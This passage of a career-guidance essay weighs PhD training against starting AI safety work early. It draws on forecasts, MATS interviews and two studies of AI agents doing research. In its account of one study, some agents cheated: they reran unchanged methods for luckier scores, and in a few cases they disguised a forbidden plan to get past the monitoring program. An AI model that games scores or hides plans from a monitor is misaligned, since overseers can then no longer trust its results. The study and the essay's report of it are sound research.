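An employee can reduce the pressure by living on much less than the full salary and by writing down, before starting, what would make them resign. Those conditions are easier to set before the shares are worth anything.

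### Questions to ask an employer

Candidates can ask most of these questions at a company, government institute, nonprofit or university. Specific examples are more useful than assurances, and people who recently left may answer more freely than the hiring manager.

- When did safety concerns last change a decision here, and what did the change cost? An employer that cannot think of an example may never have faced a hard choice, or may always have made the same one.
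- Who can overrule my team, and can we take a disagreement to the board?
- Which models, data and internal records will I be able to use? At a nonprofit or institute, ask which company controls that access and whether it can withdraw it.
- Who has to approve what I publish, and what have they refused or redacted in the past year?
- Whom may I talk to outside the organisation about a safety concern, and how? Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for contact with auditors, and a new employee should get the existing ones in writing.
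- Could my work make the models more capable or easier to sell, and what would I do if my manager moved me to a product team?
- Who pays for this job, how long will the money last, and what happened to the staff the last time a team closed?
- What would I lose by resigning after one year, including shares, and would any agreement stop me from criticising the organisation afterwards?

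## How long to train when AI is automating part of the work

A PhD usually takes four to six years. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Resolution, thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to Reed's summary of an interview with him. If Irving is right, someone who starts a PhD now may finish too late to help. But Resolution does not currently plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, and a PhD is one of the main ways to learn to work without it.

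Some advisers tell newcomers to start work as soon as they can, because the time in which they can be useful may be short. Others recommend building deep expertise, because AI will probably take over the routine work first.

### The case for starting soon

Benjamin Todd rewrote his career guide, *80,000 Hours*, for a new edition in May 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*. In an interview with Qureshi, he said it is useful to forecast when AI will be able to do AI research by itself. A company could then run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers, and progress might speed up very suddenly. In February he talked to people in the San Francisco Bay Area whose forecasting records impressed him, and was shocked that many gave a 10% chance of this happening within the year. He also cited Jack Clark's estimate of 60% by the end of 2028.

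Some people conclude that everyone should plan for the shortest scenario. The world would be least prepared in that case, so each person's help would matter most, and anyone who guessed wrong could do something else later. On this view, a newcomer would take a short course, ask people in the field what they need, and apply for every suitable job and fellowship. Todd has seen people change careers this way within months, and he recommends an article by Matt Beard, an 80,000 Hours adviser, on how to do it in three months.

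Todd doesn't think everyone should hurry, though. Besides the shortest scenario, he describes one in which automated AI researchers arrive in the early 2030s and another in which progress stalls for decades. A student who will still be at university in 2029 can do little about the shortest scenario. Todd guesses that someone with ten years' experience in government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. He therefore thinks it can make sense for young people to bet on having a few more years to prepare, even though they may be too late. People with established careers have less to gain from further preparation and can concentrate on the near term.

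### The case for a PhD

80,000 Hours argues in its guide to technical research, which the safety researchers Adam Gleave, Jacob Hilton and Rohin Shah reviewed, that the decision to do a PhD should not depend much on when powerful AI arrives. How well a person suits a particular PhD probably matters more than the delay it causes, because some people are far more effective in one job than another. PhD students can also do useful safety research before they graduate, and people spend the first couple of years of almost any career learning the basics anyway. Students who learn that they have less time than they thought can drop out fairly easily.

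These are good arguments against treating a PhD as five wasted years. But the guide is a few years old and was written for a scenario in which transformative AI arrives by the end of the 2030s. If Irving's two to three years is closer to the truth, a five-year delay is a far greater disadvantage, and even a very good fit might not make up for it.

Preparing to apply for a PhD can add to the delay. Applicants in machine learning usually need publications and references, and the guide says they may have to spend a year or two as research assistants to get them. Someone starting without either could therefore need five to eight years in total. The guide also warns that many students find a PhD isolating, and that how much they learn depends heavily on a supervisor whose quality is hard to judge in advance.

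According to the guide, the main benefit of a PhD is probably practice in setting and carrying out a research agenda. Many employers expect this ability to become more valuable as AI improves.

### What employers expect AI to take over

In interviews with MATS in late 2025, some teams at frontier AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. They were moving towards agents that write whole software features on their own. Experienced engineers got much more out of these tools than junior ones, because they could see when the code was badly designed and tell the agent what to fix. Junior engineers often accepted whatever the agent produced, and someone had to rewrite it later.

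The organisations therefore expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work, and more people with research taste and strategic judgement who can work well with others and direct AI systems.

MATS sorts people in the field into three types. Iterators quickly run experiments on someone else's research agenda. Connectors create new agendas. Amplifiers help other people's work by managing projects, supporting researchers, and turning technical findings into action. Employers mostly wanted Iterators at the time of the interviews, but a majority of the technical organisations thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years.

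Automation could change the balance between ideas and the labour of testing them. Teichman wrote in the comments on his report that one Connector with a new agenda typically founds an organisation, and everyone else iterates. One good idea can keep a team of Iterators busy for years. If agents could run the same experiments in a few weeks, the organisation would soon need another good idea. The conceptual ability that MIRI looked for in 2016 would then regain some of its value. Today's Connectors would often find out much sooner than MIRI's theorists did whether an idea was good.

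But Connectors could become more valuable without employers needing many more of them. If one person can direct a hundred agents, a few people may be enough to set the agendas for the whole field. A reader of the MATS report worried about this and asked whether anyone had checked the accuracy of its 2024 predictions. Teichman replied that MATS had not done so formally. His impression was that AI companies still wanted Iterators, while admitting that AI would largely replace their skills in a few years. The companies were looking for Iterators with extreme research taste, or people who could also do some of a Connector's work.

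The forecast also leaves open how anyone would acquire research taste. Many researchers learn which experiments are worth running by spending a few years running other people's. If employers stop hiring for that work, a PhD may become one of the few ways for a beginner to get paid to learn.

### Why partial automation can make a job more valuable

Todd expects many organisations to have fewer juniors and more managers, but he thinks people are too quick to assume that automation destroys jobs. When banks introduced cash machines, each branch needed about half as many tellers. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers rose for another 20 years. It fell only when customers started banking on their phones.

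He sees the first half of this pattern in software engineering. Engineers who each run ten agents say they are busier than before, because the agents write more code than anyone has time to check. The ability to review code has become more valuable as writing it has become easier.

Todd advises looking for skills that are hard to automate completely, become more useful as AI improves, produce something society could use much more of, and can't be learned quickly by other people. Research judgement meets these criteria well. Safety organisations can use more research. METR, for example, told Todd that it had about 30 excellent projects but only enough staff to do one or two of them in the next quarter. Setting up and running standard experiments meets the criteria poorly, because agents may soon be able to do all of it.

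Todd also warns that the change could come abruptly. If AI can do 0.5% of a job this year and its share grows eightfold annually, it will do 4% next year, 32% the year after, and all of it the year after that. Hiring figures would show almost no sign of this for the first two years.

### Agents working towards a clear score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* provides some of the best evidence that AI can do an Iterator's job. For each of ten failures, such as deception or sycophancy, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read about earlier attempts, propose a way to retrain a small model, and write up the method before seeing any result. It would then train the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks and disqualified it if its general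 abilities had clearly declined. A method scored zero overall unless it improved every benchmark.

The researchers also paid 28 people to propose methods for seven of the failures. These people had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea, and did so for all seven failures. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so running five for that long would have cost roughly $130, not counting the chips. A person paid $150 an hour could cost $1,200 for eight hours of work.

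The contest favored the agents. The people could not see how their ideas performed and then improve them, which is most of what an Iterator does. The agents could, and their result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. The researchers accept both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

The experiment also had a more worrying result for anyone relying on research taste. The researchers started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well, so in this setting an experienced person's opinion about which method to try first had no detectable benefit.

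People still made the most important choices. They decided which failures to study, chose and validated the benchmarks, and wrote the rules. The agents mostly varied methods already in the literature, and 98% of their proposals for sycophancy used the same basic approach. The agents also needed supervision, because 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) involved cheating. In most of these cases, the agent reran an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but in some it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed it.

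In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit measured only those ten failures, so a similar score does not mean the two versions were equally safe.

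Most of the researchers were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and they used Claude models both to do the research and to monitor it for cheating, so the company was largely measuring its own product. The researchers have published their code, which lets others check some of the work. They acknowledge that the findings may not apply to research without a clear score, and that people at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas than the 28 people they recruited.

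Anthropic's broadest estimate, from September 2026, is that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic measured this itself, using its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervise the work Claude leads. The figure covers AI research in general, so it does not measure how much of a safety researcher's job Claude could do. Even if the true share is much lower, the rise within six months is a reason not to base a five-year plan on what agents could do last year.

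### Agents working on an open question

Agents do much worse when nobody gives them a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first question was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The second was how to detect that a model trained on tables of data is facing data unlike what it expects. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Anthropic's models, and a separate budget for chips. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as if for a conference.

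The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa called the methodological choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few that did not work.

The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They fixed faults in rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the runs, most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed had expected an agent to get stuck on errors. The agents' starting hypotheses were also sensible and similar to those of the original authors.

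The agents had trouble deciding what to do next. On the personas question, the agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and finished with more than half of their budget for using the models unspent. They got AI reviews of their drafts, and no draft passed. The reviews included many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, mixed in with minor complaints, but the agents added caveats when they needed to rethink the experiments. A supervisor would probably recognise all of these problems from working with weak first-year students.

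Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the work, and had already answered the questions their own way. Agents might also do better on incremental questions that need less creativity, and the team does not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. They plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may do better.

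The two experiments support most of what MATS's interviewees predicted. The same model, Opus 4.8, was very good at improving a score and poor at deciding what would answer a question. The experiments also suggest that "research taste" is too broad a term. Choosing among known methods for a well-defined problem already seems to need little human help, but people are still needed to notice when an experiment cannot answer the question.

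People may need this second ability most in alignment research, where many tasks are hard to check. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, people and AI reviewers might both miss a systematic error and become confident in an unsafe system. Nguyen could spot the faulty reasoning because he had spent months on the same question. Someone who had only ever approved an agent's results might have missed it.

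Nobody knows how long people will keep their advantage over AI in judgement. On the speed of progress, Irving is most unsure whether models will remain much better at tasks with easily verified answers than at tasks requiring judgement, intuition and long-term planning. If that gap closes within two or three years, a newcomer who started a PhD to develop research judgement would develop it too late as well.

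### How much training has to improve someone's work

As a simple illustration, suppose the work loses its value for good at a constant rate *h*, which is roughly the chance of this happening in any one year. The chance that the work is still valuable after *T* years is then e^(−*hT*), and the window in which it is valuable lasts 1/*h* years on average.

Someone who starts now and produces one unit of useful work a year can expect to produce 1/*h* units in total. Someone who first trains for *T* years and then produces *m* units a year can expect to produce *m* × e^(−*hT*)/*h*. The totals are equal when *m* = e^(*hT*), so training increases expected total output only if *m* is greater than e^(*hT*).

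| Training time | Required multiple if the expected window is 5 years | Required multiple if the expected window is 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| 5 years | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 7 years (2 as a research assistant, then a PhD) | 4.1 | 1.4 |

A three-month course is probably worth taking whether the expected window is five years or 20, if it teaches anything useful. To be worth it, a five-year PhD has to make someone 2.7 times as productive if the expected window is five years, which is a lot to ask, but only 1.3 times as productive if it is 20. If Clark's 60% is right and research loses its value as soon as AI can do it, the PhD has to make them more than five times as productive.

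The same model gives a more exact version of Todd's advice to look for the "optimal year", when a person's growing ability to help is balanced by the falling value of that help. Another year of training is worthwhile if it improves output by more than the delay reduces its value, which means a gain of more than about 22% with a five-year window or 5% with a 20-year one. Many students could gain 22% in the first year of a PhD but not in the fifth, so the best choice may be to start one and leave before the end.

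Todd's example of a government official passes this test. With a five-year window, ten years of preparation must multiply the official's output by about 7.4 to be worthwhile, and Todd guessed that it would multiply it by at least 10. But the official would have only a 14% chance of being ready in time. The average is favorable because the official could do a great deal in those few cases. A person may reasonably decline that bet, especially if they would regret having spent the whole period preparing.

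The model leaves out several things that favour a PhD. It assumes that students do nothing useful until they graduate. If they produce half as much as they would in a job, the required multiple for five years falls from 2.7 to about 1.9 with the short window, and from 1.3 to about 1.1 with the long one. The model also omits the value of skills that transfer to other work. Someone who learns to design good experiments can use that skill in another science, or to evaluate AI systems for a regulator, once they are no longer needed in alignment research.

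People who go straight into a job also improve, so the fair comparison for a PhD graduate is someone who has spent five years learning at work, perhaps from a better supervisor than the university could offer. Some people become research leads this way, without a PhD, and the 80,000 Hours guide says the distinction between leading and contributing has blurred at some large AI companies. Early work may also be worth more per year if, as Todd thinks, the field becomes less neglected over time.

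The most important assumption is that all work loses its value at the same rate. Suppose instead that running experiments stays valuable for three years on average, and setting research directions for ten. Someone who starts now and only runs experiments can expect three years of useful work. Someone who trains for five years to set directions has a 61% chance of finding that work still valuable. Allowing for the chance that it isn't, they can expect about six years of useful work. Training would then be worthwhile even if they produced only half as much each year as the person who started now. The advantage disappears if the person who started early learns to set directions on the job, or if AI learns to do both kinds of work at about the same time.
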